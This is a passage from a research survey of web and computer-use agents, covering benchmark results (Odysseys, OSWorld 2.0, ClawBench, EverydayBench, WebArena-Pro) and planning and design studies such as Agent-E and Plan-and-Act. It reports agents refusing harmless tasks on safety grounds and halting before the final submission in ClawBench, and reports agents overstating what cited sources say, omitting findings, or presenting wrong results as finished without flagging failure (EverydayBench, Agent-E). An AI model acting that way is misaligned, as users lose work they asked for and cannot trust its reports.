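Scores on Odysseys rose steeply within six months. In October 2026, *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether agents repair their own mistakes, reported 82.1% for GPT-5.5, 81.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 77.9% for the open model Kimi-K3. These figures are Pass@3, and several other conditions had also changed.

| | April 2026 | October 2026 |
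|---|---|---|
| Steps allowed | 100 | 150 |
| Runs per task | One | Three; one success is enough |
| Evidence the judge receives | Actions and screenshots | Also terminal output and tool responses |
| Best score | 44.5% (Opus 4.6) | 82.1% (GPT-5.5) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 6.5% | 24.1% |

The last row is the most useful because the same model appears in both columns. Its score nearly quadrupled without new training, so the new conditions alone must have a large effect.

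Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 59.5% at 150 steps in a single run. By a rough calculation, its Pass@3 could be anywhere from 59.5%, if it always failed the same tasks, to about 93%, if every task had the same chance of success on each independent run. All three of the October scores fall within that range. The newer models are probably better than Opus 4.6, but we can't tell from these scores by how much.

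The judge's extra evidence may also affect the scores. Agents that work through a command line leave few screenshots, so a judge that relies on screenshots can miss some of their work. On *MyPCBench* (2026), a test of tasks on a user's personal computer that uses the original Odysseys judge, GPT-5.5's official success rate is 45.1%. Hu and colleagues measured 85.0% with their own judge, though part of the increase again comes from counting the best of three runs.

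Some models are far behind even on the easy tasks. In *WebAnything* (2026), also from October, the model completed 2 of the 45 easy tasks before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it satisfied 54 of 208 criteria, up from 41, on the 44 tasks that had valid results both times.

### OSWorld 2.0: most of the points, fewer than half the tasks

OSWorld 2.0 gives a somewhat steadier measure of progress, because its main leaderboard uses a limit of 500 steps. Its 108 tasks combine desktop programs with 31 self-hosted websites, and the research group Epoch AI puts the median time for a skilled person at about 1.6 hours per task. Tasks in the original OSWorld are much shorter, and the best score there is 86.1%, according to Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards*. In early December 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, completing 44.3% of tasks with a partial score of 77.7%.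 The best results for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 20.6% and 54.8%.

A completed task counts as 100% in the partial score, so Opus 5 must have earned about 60% of the available points on the tasks it failed, and Opus 4.8 about 43%. The tasks have 27 checkpoints on average, so an agent that misses one fails the task but loses little of its partial score. Agents typically fail because they lose track of something that is no longer on the screen or has changed since they last looked. Snorkel AI describes agents that repeat earlier work, miss updates and carry on with outdated plans.

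The 44.3% should be treated with some caution, because the leaderboard also lists Opus 5 at the same effort setting with 31.4%, and gives no reason for the difference. The exact figure, 44.33%, doesn't match a whole number of tasks out of 108, but it does match 43 out of 97, so some tasks may be missing from that entry. Published scores can also be based on different sets of tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026), for example, used the release of 8 August and only the 82 tasks that run offline. The leaderboard has no entries for Opus 5.5 or the GPT-6 models, so the current best agents may well do better.

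### ClawBench: stopping before the last click

Odysseys avoids purchases and bookings, the tasks a user most needs the agent to finish. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 such tasks across 144 live sites, including orders, appointments and job applications. A browser extension blocked the final request before it reached the site, so the agent could press "Submit" without buying anything. An LLM judge then compared the blocked request and the rest of the run with a person's run of the task.

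Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 only 6.5%. Sonnet 4.6 also judged the results, but human graders gave it almost the same score, 34.6%, so there is no sign of bias towards its own results.

Six of the eight models failed many times at the final confirmation page, after doing the preparation but without submitting the order or form. Caution learned in training may explain some of these failures, since the models also refused some harmless tasks on safety grounds. It is sensible for an agent to stop and ask the user for confirmation, but the task remains unfinished if nobody confirms it.

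GPT-5.4 often gave up much earlier, averaging 13 browser actions per task and quitting 85 of its 153 runs. It had similarly abandoned its own plans on Odysseys. Sonnet 4.6 took longer to fail, with a median of 120 actions in failed runs and 64 in successful ones. Many of the long runs consisted of repeated attempts to get past bot protection or reach the final submission, so more steps would probably not have helped.

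### EverydayBench: claims that go beyond the source

*Everyday Bench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether an agent's finished product is good enough to use. Its 77 tasks include comparing products, planning trips and compiling research, and many answers can be acceptable. The grading system opens the web pages that the agent cites and checks whether they support its claims. An LLM judge then scores each part of the result from 1 to 5. A result passes if it scores at least 85% overall and no part scores below 3. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place with 54.5%.

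The most common research fault among the strongest agents was claiming more than the cited page supported. For example, when a bookstore wanted sourced ideas for growing its newsletter, Opus 5.5 proposed a referral scheme with rewards ranging from a public thank-you to store credit. The page it cited mentioned only the thank-you. Agents usually lost one point for this fault, but it would mislead a user who trusted the citation.

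Nearly as often, the agent learned something important and left it out of the result. While collecting US wage figures for software developers, GPT-6.1 Sol found that the official category also includes software testers, but its table and summary didn't mention this. Opus 4.6's empty documents on Odysseys are an extreme case of the same problem, since the agent had done the research but delivered none of it to the user.

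Huang and colleagues reran any attempt that timed out or crashed until it finished cleanly, so the pass rates leave out these failures, which a user would experience as a failed first try. The pass rates also depended heavily on the harness. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.5% of the tasks when run in OpenAI's Codex and 13.0% when run in Qwen Code.

### WebArena-Pro: work that never reaches the website

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), also published in November, returns to self-hosted sites like WebArena's. Its 300 tasks cover 20 applications, including email, accounting, photo storage and flight search. GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex and Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each completed 62.3% of the tasks within 50 browser actions.

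Tasks that involved more than one site were harder for every agent. GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate fell from 67.2% on single-site tasks to 52.1% on cross-site ones, and Opus 5.5's fell from 65.7% to 55.2%. Here too the harness made a large difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 29.3% of the tasks with a basic browser harness and 48.0% with OpenCode, a coding agent that also has a terminal and can work with files.

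The coding agents often did the work and then failed to put it where the user needed it. In one task, Kimi 3.1 Pro collected order and contact details from two applications and prepared a sales order in a third. It ran out of steps before saving, and the last screenshot shows the order marked "Not Saved". GPT-6.1 Sol wrote all six requested program files on its own machine but did not finish creating them in the user's online storage.

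The five coding agents failed 633 runs in total. They earned partial credit in 59% of these runs and reached the step limit in only 14.5%, so in most of them the agent stopped on its own before completing the task.

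## Agent-E: eight design principles from one system

*Agent-E* (Abuelsaad, Akkil and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to work out which design choices prevent the errors described so far. It describes a web agent that the company Emergence AI released in July 2024, counts how often the agent failed without reporting it, and draws eight design principles from the experience of building it. The paper did not test the principles one by one, but later studies have tested several of them.

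### How Agent-E divides the work

Agent-E has two agents, both running on GPT-4 Turbo. The planner splits the user's task into subtasks and passes them to the browser agent one at a time. The browser agent carries out each subtask on the page without having to handle the whole task, then reports back, so the planner never has to read page code.

The paper's example is a request to find the price of a Canva Teams subscription and the minimum number of users it requires. A run of this kind works as follows:

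1. The planner writes a plan and hands out a subtask, here "Navigate to the plans and pricing section".
2. A new browser agent starts with an empty record. It receives this subtask but no history of earlier ones.
3. The browser agent requests a view of the page, in which every element has an identifying number, and chooses an action such as a click.
4. Ordinary code carries out the action and returns a sentence about its effect. If the click only opened a menu, the agent learns that it still has to pick an entry.
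5. When the agent considers the subtask done, it sends the planner a summary of its actions, or an answer if the planner asked a question.
6. The planner decides what is still missing, such as the minimum number of users, and gives the next subtask to a fresh browser agent.

Starting each subtask with an empty record keeps the model's input short and free of old pages that could distract it. The drawback is that the planner receives only the summary. If the browser agent reported Canva's price but left out that it was per user, nothing in the planner's input would show that this detail was missing.

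The browser agent can read a page in three ways. It can request only the text, which suits a summary, or only the input fields, buttons and links, which suits a search. It can also request everything, which is the most complete view and the longest. The views differ greatly in length, because the full code of YouTube's home page comes to about 800,000 tokens. The model picks the view and can try another if the first doesn't show what it needs.

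Abuelsaad and colleagues call the feedback in step 4 change observation. Immediately after each action, the code uses a browser feature to detect changes to the DOM and describes them in a sentence. From a typical reply, the agent learns that it clicked element 25 and that a popup has appeared. On a flight site, for example, typing a departure city opens a list of airports, and without the feedback the agent may assume that it has already set the airport. The code writes these sentences using fixed rules, so they require no extra model call.

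### Failures that the agent reported, and failures it didn't

Agent-E completed 73.1% of WebVoyager's 643 tasks, compared with 57.1% for the best earlier agent that worked from screenshots and 52.6% for the best that worked from text. These are old results from an easy test, and Agent-E succeeded on only 28% of tasks when Xue and colleagues tested it on Online-Mind2Web. Agent-E needed an average of 25 model calls per task, about 6 by the planner and 19 by the browser agent. Successful runs took 150 seconds and failed runs took 220.

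The more lasting contribution was a second measure, whether the agent reported its own failures. Five people ran the tasks, marked the results and noted whether the agent had reported each failure. The agent failed and reported it in 14.1% of runs, and failed without reporting it in 12.8%. The table gives these percentages for several websites, along with the percentage of wrong results among the runs that the agent presented as done.

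| Website | Completed | Reported failure | Unreported failure | Wrong among runs presented as done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 27.3 | 4.5 | 68.2 | 71 |
| Google Flights | 35.7 | 57.1 | 7.1 | 17 |
| Apple | 74.4 | 9.3 | 16.3 | 18 |
| GitHub | 82.9 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 6 |
| Wolfram Alpha | 95.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| All 15 sites | 73.1 | 14.1 | 12.8 | 15 |

Agent-E had similar success rates on Booking.com and Google Flights, but its failures affected users very differently. On Google Flights, the agent usually reported that it had failed, so the user could take over. On Booking.com, it nearly always presented a result, and about seven in ten of those results were wrong. Each site has only 40 to 46 tasks, but the difference in how often the agent reported failure is far too large to be chance.

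Agent-E usually reported a failure when something technical stopped it, such as a button it couldn't operate or a site that blocked it. Unreported failures tended to come from overlooked requirements. The agent might treat every search result as matching the search terms, or miss that a date field had reset after an entry in the wrong format. The page shows no error in these cases, so the agent has to check its result against the request.

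An agent could avoid unreported failures entirely by giving up on every task, so the measure is only informative alongside the success rate.

### The eight principles

The table restates the principles in plain words and lists the support that the paper gives for each.

| Principle | Support in the paper |
|---|---|
| 1. Give the agent a small set of basic actions that it can combine. | The developers judged five actions sufficient for most web tasks: read the page, click, type, open an address and press keys. |
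| 2. For complex tasks, separate planning from execution. | In one example, the planner learned that a search had found nothing, concluded that the query was too narrow and made a new plan. |
| 3. Remove irrelevant material from what the model reads. | In one example, the agent used the full view to operate a page and the text view to summarise it. |
| 4. Tell the model in words what each action did. | The Canva run is an example, and the paper describes similar cases on ESPN and flight sites. |
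| 5. Involve a person when the task is unclear or an action is critical. | None. The evaluation switched off the agent's ability to ask the user. |
| 6. Learn from past runs, and turn repeated tasks into faster fixed routines. | None. This is a proposal for making the agent cheaper and more reliable. |
| 7. Limit what the agent may do, for example which sites it may visit. | None. The paper lists possible limits. |
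| 8. Decide whether the agent should be general or specialised. | None. The developers built no specialised version for comparison. |

Abuelsaad and colleagues never reran the tasks with a component removed, so we can't tell from the 73.1% which parts of the design helped. We can't tell from the comparison with older agents either, because those agents differed from Agent-E in many ways, including their instructions and whether they used screenshots.

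### Fewer actions

Three months after Agent-E, Yang, Liu and colleagues (*AgentOccam*, 2024) ran the missing kind of experiment on their own agent. They started from WebArena's basic agent with GPT-4 Turbo and added one change at a time, running all 812 tasks at each stage.

| Version, each including the changes above it | Success rate | Steps per task | Observation tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
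| Basic agent | 16.5% | 6.2 | 2,210 |
| Fewer kinds of action | 25.9% | 13.3 | 1,652 |
| No scrolling; the model receives the whole page | 31.7% | 12.7 | 3,376 |
| Simplified page text | 37.1% | 12.0 | 2,891 |
| Selected elements from earlier pages | 38.2% | 8.6 | 3,051 |
| Planning actions | 43.1% | 9.0 | 2,931 |

The biggest gain came from a change that mainly removed actions. Yang and colleagues took out hovering, switching tabs, opening addresses directly and several others that the model misused, and added actions for taking notes and for ending the task with an answer. The new version also worked for twice as many steps before stopping, so part of the gain may come from the extra steps.

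Removing scrolling added another 5.8 points. The basic agent tended to scroll up and down when it was stuck, much as GPT-5.5 did in the WebArena-Lite audit two years later. Scrolling was unnecessary when the agent had the whole page.

A short list of actions is still not always best. Han had to add hovering to the competition agent because some charts show their values only when the mouse pointer is over them. With this change and the repair to the click coordinates, the agent solved four of five such tasks, all of which had failed before. Han also added an action that selects a text box, clears it, types into it and reads back the result, because clicking and typing separately had sometimes sent the text to the wrong place without a visible error. Han's rule is to add a combined action only if it prevents a kind of silent failure. This is a more precise version of Agent-E's first principle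 with better evidence, although the tests are small.

### Cleaner pages

AgentOccam's third change is the closest test of Agent-E's advice to remove noise. Pages often contain the same words twice, once as a link and once as the text inside it. Yang and colleagues merged these duplicates and converted tables and lists to a compact format, which cut the observation by 14% and raised the success rate by 5.4 points. When they repeated the experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash on 190 tasks, the change added 5.8 points.

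Showing the whole page had doubled the length of the observation and raised the success rate, so length alone can't have been the problem. Simplifying pages also made the agent less successful on some tasks. On GitLab tasks, the success rate fell from 35.0% to 26.7%, and it recovered only partly when the agent could also see elements from earlier pages.

Newer models gain much less. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) removed duplicated text from the accessibility tree and tested Gemini 3 Flash on 655 WebArena tasks, with three runs of each version. Removing the text raised the average success rate from 41.4% to 42.6% with a limit of 10 steps, but lowered it from 45.4% to 44.8% with a limit of 15. Both differences are within the variation between runs. By comparison, allowing five more steps without removing any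 text raised the success rate by about four points. The token savings from removing the text were more consistent, at 11% to 12% of the total.

Their pruning was mild, and the accessibility tree is already a condensed view. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) tested much heavier cuts on raw HTML. It used WorkArena, a set of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, where pages are 40,000 to 500,000 tokens long. The best pruning program kept about a fifth of each page. With the open model Qwen3.5-122B, it cut the time per step from 65.7 to 30.2 seconds, but the success rate fell to 84% of its level with full pages.

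Pruning a page safely is hard because very little of it matters and the important part varies. To find that part, Enomoto and colleagues deleted details from pages in successful runs and checked whether the agent then failed. They narrowed each deletion down to a minimal set of details whose removal was enough to cause failure. On WorkArena, these sets contained about two details on average, such as one label and the current value of one field. A pruning method is safe for a given page only if it keeps the entire set.

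The agent needed different page details in the study's two tests. On WebLinx, where the agent predicts a single next action, deleting all visible text removed something essential in 59.5% of cases. On WorkArena it did so in 30.5% of cases, and hidden attributes of form fields mattered more. This supports a remark by Abuelsaad and colleagues that what counts as noise depends on the task. A model can choose what to keep, as Agent-E does when it picks a view, but this can be slow. When a separate model selected individual elements from WorkArena pages, it took 106 seconds per page, longer than an entire step with the full page.

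Removing noise is therefore still a good way to save time and money. But the evidence no longer supports it as a way to make a strong model more accurate, and heavy pruning makes agents perform worse.

### Reporting what an action did

Han's agent uses a version of change observation. Before and after each action, the harness records the page's address, title, number of elements, amount of text, scroll position and selected element. If none of these has changed, the harness notifies the model and includes the name of the element the model clicked.

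The first version of these notes was sometimes wrong because it covered only changes to the main page, while many sites display charts and documents in an embedded frame, a page within the page. When a click inside a frame worked, the model still received a note that no change had been detected, and it abandoned an action that had succeeded. Wrong feedback can therefore do more harm than no feedback. Han fixed this by monitoring the frame as well.

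Even accurate notes did not stop the agent from looping on the ten tasks where Han tested them. However, those notes reported only that nothing had happened. Agent-E's feedback can also describe what did happen, such as a menu opening. The fourth principle is plausible, but no study here has tested it by removing that kind of feedback from an agent and measuring the difference.

Feedback can also help the harness. In one task, the agent needed Bolivia's 2024 score for group grievance from a dashboard in an embedded frame. Two ordinary clicks on "Bolivia" had no effect. After the second, the harness detected that the frame had not changed and sent the click directly to the element. The dashboard then loaded Bolivia's data, and the agent solved the task, which it had failed in every earlier run.

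Many of Han's failures occurred simply because the model's correct decisions were not carried out on the page, so a better planner would not have prevented them. In 22% of typing actions, the model had followed its instructions for pressing Enter, but the harness never pressed the key. In 15 of 305 runs, the model ended its replies with stray control markers, and the harness typed them into search boxes. The success rate was 7.7% in the affected runs that Han could score and 41.7% in the others. Correcting the click coordinates and making some smaller changes raised the number of solved tasks from 8 to 20 out of 24.

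### Web$hell: commands in place of clicks

*WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) replaces all the usual browser actions with typed commands. Fixed rules translate each page into numbered records without a model call, and the agent uses the commands to search and operate those records.

On a clothing site, for example, one record might contain the word "Medium", a note that it belongs to the "Size" column, and the number of the action that selects it. The agent runs "execute" with that number. A form's fields and its submit button become a single action. After every command, the interface compares the old page with the new one and lists what changed, which is another form of change observation. It also keeps the old page, so the agent can look something up again without going back.

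Kim and colleagues ran every agent on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Web$hell completed 67.9% of 789 tasks from WebArena Verified. The next best agent in the main comparison, which combined web search, a browser and saved files, completed 57.8%. The difference can come from how the page is presented to the agent. In one task, the agents had to find an old article in a news archive. The second-best agent saw the search form as an unlabelled box and button, and it kept clicking "load more" until it ran out of turns. Web$hell kept the form's label, and its agent used the search.

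The ten-point lead may be misleading because the main comparison left out a strong alternative. In a preliminary test on 100 of the tasks, a simpler agent with web search and a browser but no saved files completed 74.0%. That figure has a margin of error of about nine points, so it is unclear whether Web$hell is better.

The simpler agent could read each page as plain text or as an accessibility tree, which resembles Agent-E's choice of views. In that comparison, three browser agents that used one type of observation, including Agent-E and AgentOccam, averaged 54.7% on the same tasks. But the simpler agent often read the same page both ways to check that nothing was missing, and each of its model calls took in seven times as much text as the browser agents' calls. It could also search the web, so the extra view may not explain its lead.

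When Kim and colleagues gave this agent saved files and let it read only selected passages, its success on these tasks fell. It found the relevant text but not the buttons that went with it. They tested this connection directly in Web$hell by removing the links between information and the actions that went with it. Success fell and costs rose on both sets of navigation tasks. An agent evidently benefits from seeing what it can do with a piece of text as it reads it. They did not remove Web$hell's report of what each action changed, so they did not test feedback separately.

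### Planners, specialists and people

No one has tested Agent-E with and without its planner, but two comparisons suggest that a separate planner is not essential. Yang and colleagues ran Agent-E and AgentOccam on 129 WebVoyager tasks with fixed answers. AgentOccam, a single agent that can revise its own plan, solved 70 and Agent-E solved 67. Agent-E did better on Wolfram Alpha, where its more detailed plans seemed to help, and AgentOccam did better on Google Search. On the leaderboard for the WebRetriever test, which Han reproduces, Agent-E scored 9%, Browser Use 11% and SeeAct 6%, all with GPT-4o. Anthropic's own agent scored 47% with Claude Opus 4.8.

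Yang and colleagues tested specialisation directly by combining AgentOccam with 14 strategies that other researchers had written by hand for WebArena. Success on shopping tasks rose from 40.6% to 46.5%, but it fell from 45.6% to 36.3% on the shop's administration pages and from 43.1% to 41.1% overall. In one forum task, the agent had already found the right forum but kept leaving because it was following an instruction to consult the alphabetical list. Specialised instructions can help on the tasks they were written for and mislead the agent elsewhere, which is roughly what the eighth principle predicts. The test used GPT-4 Turbo, and a current model might be better at ignoring advice that doesn't fit.

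The evidence for learning from past runs is mixed. In Hajimiri and colleagues' WebArena tests, three methods that do this performed no better overall than a plain agent with five more steps.

None of these studies ran a controlled test of guardrails or human involvement. Han's agent obeyed the competition's rules once the software made forbidden actions impossible, but that shows only that the limits held. Abuelsaad and colleagues suggest that the agent should ask a person for help when it recognises that it cannot complete a task, but on Booking.com, Agent-E recognised this in only 4.5% of runs. In the 68.2% of runs that ended in an unreported failure, it would have had no reason to ask, so a person would have to confirm important actions even when the agent has detected no problem.

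## PlanAhead: whether the form of a plan matters

Agent-E's planner gives its plan as a series of subtasks, and most other planners also write ordered lists. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) tests whether another form works better. In its test system, PlanAhead, a planner writes a single plan from the task and a screenshot of the first page. An executor then has up to 30 actions to carry out the plan, without replanning. On hard WebArena tasks, no form was reliably best, and all had success rates below 6%.

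### Four ways to write a plan

The table shows how each form might look for the Lisbon hotel booking.

| Form | What the planner writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | A numbered list of subtasks | 1. Search for Lisbon, 14 to 16 May. 2. Limit the price to €150. 3. Filter for free cancellation. 4. Book a double room. |
| Checklist | Conditions to meet, in any order | ☐ The dates are 14 to 16 May. ☐ The room costs less than €150. ☐ Cancellation is free. ☐ The booking is complete. |
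| Pseudocode | Steps with conditions and loops, like a simple program | Search for Lisbon. While no room is booked: open the next hotel; if it has a refundable double under €150, book it. |
| Narrative | A paragraph of ordinary prose | Start by searching for Lisbon on the right dates. Then narrow the results to refundable doubles under €150, pick one and book it. |

The planner's instructions differed in more than the form of plan they asked for. Only the pseudocode version asked the planner to consider obstacles and unusual page layouts. All four versions told it to leave out steps that check earlier ones, so the plans offered little protection against errors that the executor didn't notice.

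### Results by form and model

To find hard tasks, Zambrano and colleagues ran a simple agent without a planner on 381 WebArena tasks, using five models and five runs each. They kept the 158 tasks that the agent failed in all 25 runs. Three of the models then served as planner and executor in all nine pairs, with five runs per task for each form of plan. The table gives success rates in percent.

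| Planner and executor | Sequential | Checklist | Pseudocode | Narrative | New plan at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini for both | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B for both | 2.1 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash for both | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini plans, Gemini executes | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.1 | Not tested |
| Average of all nine pairs | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 | Not applicable |

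Narrative plans did best on average, but only by about one solved task per run. Most of the individual scores have a standard error of 0.4 to 0.8 points, so many of the differences could be due to chance. Zambrano and colleagues suggest that GPT models do better with prose and Qwen with checklists, which fits some of the pairs but not others. The choice of planner mattered about as much as the form of the plan. With sequential plans, Gemini completed 3.0% of the tasks when it planned for itself and 5.1% when GPT-4.1 mini planned for it.

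Between them, the planning set-ups solved 45 of the 158 tasks at least once, and Zambrano and colleagues credit planning with making these tasks achievable. But fixed plans alone gave each task 180 new attempts, compared with 25 attempts without a plan. More attempts without a plan would probably have solved some of these tasks, since the number that the simple agent had never solved fell from 188 after one run to 158 after five. The researchers did not give the simple agent the same number of extra attempts.

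### One fixed plan or constant replanning

The last column of the table is for an agent that rewrites a sequential plan before every action. It matched or beat the fixed sequential plan with all three models, though never by more than 0.7 points. The two approaches reached similar scores in different ways. Zambrano and colleagues split the success rate into two factors:

success rate = share of tasks solved at least once × share of successful runs on those tasks

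With Gemini, replanning solved a wider range of tasks than the fixed plan (9.5% against 5.7%) but solved them less consistently (39% against 53%). Multiplying the two figures gives 3.7% for replanning and 3.0% for the fixed plan. However, the replanning agent did both the planning and the acting, while the fixed plan came from a separate planner, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replanning.

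A fixed plan helps an agent stay focused on its goal, because the harness can include the same plan in every prompt. An agent that keeps rewriting its plan can lose track of what it has done. In one task, the replanning agent had to reduce a product's price by 10%. It entered the correct price but didn't save it, then took another 10% off the new price, and repeated this until it ran out of actions. In another, it had to find the walking time between two universities. It assumed that it had already clicked "Go" and spent its remaining actions waiting for a result.

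A fixed plan is weak because the planner writes it before seeing most of the site. Even on easy tasks, executors sometimes failed because they searched for the exact words or sections named in the plan. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) compared the steps of two WebArena agents with the steps a person took. The agent that chose one action at a time covered 82% of the person's steps, and the agent that wrote a full plan in advance covered 58%. The study's success rates don't help much with this comparison, because both agents' overall rates are higher than their rates on any single site.

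Whether explicit planning works better than acting step by step may depend on the site. In *WebUncertainty* (2026), an agent with explicit plans scored 39.2% on WebArena's stable sites, compared with 38.2% for a step-by-step version. On WebVoyager's live sites, the planning agent scored lower, 56.6% compared with 58.1%. An agent that switched between the two approaches according to its uncertainty about the task scored 40.1% on WebArena and 63.6% on WebVoyager, so the gain from switching was substantial only on the live sites.

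### Whether agents follow their plans

A plan can only help if the agent follows it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own plans as text and measured plan adherence and order faithfulness. Plan adherence is the share of planned steps that the agent completes. Order faithfulness is stricter and requires every step that the checking program can score to occur in the planned order, although the agent may take other actions in between.

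On WebArena, 59% to 69% of runs kept the planned order when the plan had four or five steps, and 5% to 33% did when it had more than ten, depending on the model. The checking program is imprecise. On a separate set of household tasks, it agreed only weakly with two human reviewers (kappa of 0.31 and 0.34). The reviewers agreed with each other hardly any better (0.35), so people evidently also find it hard to decide whether an agent has followed a plan.

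Oota and colleagues then built software that forces the agent to follow a particular pattern. In the fixed pattern, the agent carries out one plan without changes. In the replanned pattern, it revises the remaining steps as it goes. In the hierarchical pattern, an orchestrator divides the task into subgoals for workers, much as Agent-E does. In the search pattern, the agent carries out several complete plans and a judge picks the best result. The table shows success rates (%) on 204 WebArena tasks, averaged over three runs.

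| Model | No plan | Plan as text only | Fixed | Replanned | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 | 53.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 33.2 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 31.5 | 39.5 | 57.7 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 31.8 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.8 | 30.6 |

Adding a plan as text changed the success rate by less than two points. Forcing the agent to follow a simple plan wasn't reliably better, and DeepSeek did worse with a fixed plan or with replanning than with no plan. The hierarchical pattern beat the agent without a plan by 6 to 8 points with all three models, although Qwen's result varied widely between runs.

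Search scored highest with two models but didn't help Gemma. Part of its advantage comes from having several attempts, but three unplanned runs with the same judge still scored lower. Search is also hard to use outside a test site that researchers can reset, because an agent that carried out three complete plans for the Lisbon booking might book three rooms.

No pattern was best on every task. On Mind2Web, Gemma did best with a fixed plan, while on software engineering tasks all three models did best with the hierarchical pattern. When the models chose patterns themselves, they did no better than if the same mix of patterns had been assigned to tasks at random. Judging the plan in advance wouldn't have helped much either, since the correlation between a plan's rated quality and success on the household tasks was at most 0.18.

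### Training the planner

The strongest case for a separate planner comes from *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025). *Plan-and-Act* uses Llama 3.3 70B for both the planner and the executor, and trains each separately. The table gives success rates (%) on WebArena-Lite.

| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 37.0 |
| Untrained, fixed plan | 14.2 | 23.6 |
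| Trained, fixed plan | 29.6 | 43.6 |
| Trained, new plan after every action | 44.2 | 53.9 |
| Same, with written reasoning in both roles | Not tested | 57.6 |

An untrained planner helped the weak executor but lowered the trained one's score by 13 points. The planner lacked knowledge of the websites, and its poor plans appear to have misdirected the trained executor.

A teacher model produced training plans by inferring them from the records of successful runs. It also had to link each planned step to the actions that carried it out, which kept the plans close to what the site allows. GPT-4o then wrote 10,000 similar plans, plus 5,000 aimed at the kinds of task the agent had failed in a validation test. The number of plans mattered, as the trained executor's score fell to 20.6% when the planner was trained on only the 1,113 original examples.

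Replanning added another 10 points, far more than in PlanAhead. One likely reason is that a new plan can include what the executor has found. For example, if the task is to follow the top contributor to a software project, the first plan can only include a step to identify that person. Once the executor opens the list of contributors, the next plan can give the name. The planner also received extra training in replanning, so the gain does not come from the new procedure alone.

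These results may not carry over to unfamiliar sites, because the planner and executor were both trained on tasks from WebArena's own sites. That training partly removes the main weakness of a fixed plan, since the planner already knows the site. The test is also small, with 165 tasks, and adding a trained planner with a fixed plan solved 11 more of them. Calling the planner after every action is slow, and Erdogan and colleagues suggest letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan.

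### Subgoals as a measure of progress

A plan can also serve as a record of progress. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) first analyzed why agents fail on WebArena-Lite. Their program sorted failed runs using fixed rules, and its labels matched human labels on 37 of 40 examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in a loop in 48.4% of all its runs and stopped with a wrong result in 9.5%.

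The Google DeepMind researchers then gave Gemini a list of subgoals for each task. To open the first item on a GitLab to-do list, for example, the agent has to log in, go to the list, review the items and open the first one. Before each action, it reviews its record, marks the subgoals it has completed and decides what to do next. The success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%, and the share of runs that got stuck fell to 39.9%. Wrong stops rose to 12.0%, perhaps because more runs got far enough to give an answer.

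Subgoals are a useful guide, but an agent that had to complete all of them would reject some routes that work. In a validation test with another model, 79% of the runs that completed every subgoal succeeded, but about 40% of the successful runs had skipped at least one. The model that wrote the subgoals had two worked examples for each type of website, so some of Gemini's gain may come from those examples.

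Wang and colleagues also used subgoals to train Gemma 3 12B by trial and error. Normally, the model receives a reward only for finishing the task. Their method adds a smaller reward for progress:

r′ = r + α(P(next state) − P(current state))

Here r is the usual reward, P is an estimate of progress between 0 and 1, and α weights the extra reward. An action that raises the estimate from 0.33 to 0.50 earns 0.17α even if the task is unfinished. Training on example runs had already raised Gemma's success rate from 6.4% to 30.9%, and the full method raised it to 43.0%. Without the progress reward, the success rate levelled off at about 35%. The trained model works without a separate planner, so some of the benefit of planning can come from training alone.

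### When a separate planner helps

*Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the cleanest comparisons by adding a planner to a small model. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B serves as both planner and executor. The planner can see the page but can't act on it. It gives the executor one short instruction at a time, then chooses the next after learning what the executor did and whether the page changed. This is a compromise between following a fixed plan and replanning after every action.

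Adding the planner without any training raised the success rate from 27.1% to 30.7% on WebArena-Lite, from 17.9% to 21.8% on Online-Mind2Web and from 45.5% to 59.9% on WebVoyager. The researchers then trained the executor on short, single-purpose interactions, such as setting a filter. That training improved results on full tasks only when a planner divided those tasks into similarly short pieces. A planner therefore seems most useful when the executor is good at short tasks but can't manage long ones.

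Like Agent-E's score, OpAgent's 71.6% on WebArena, from January 2026, doesn't isolate the effect of planning. The system has a planner, a module that finds where to click, a module that checks each action and another that writes the final answer. In *OpAgent*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro for three of these roles and a specially trained Qwen model for the clicking, and they wrote tips for each website. They also report 38.1% for a single model. That model was a smaller Qwen without the tips, and its score is Pass@5, not a single-run success rate. The gap of more than 33 points therefore combines the effects of a stronger model, tips, checking and planning.

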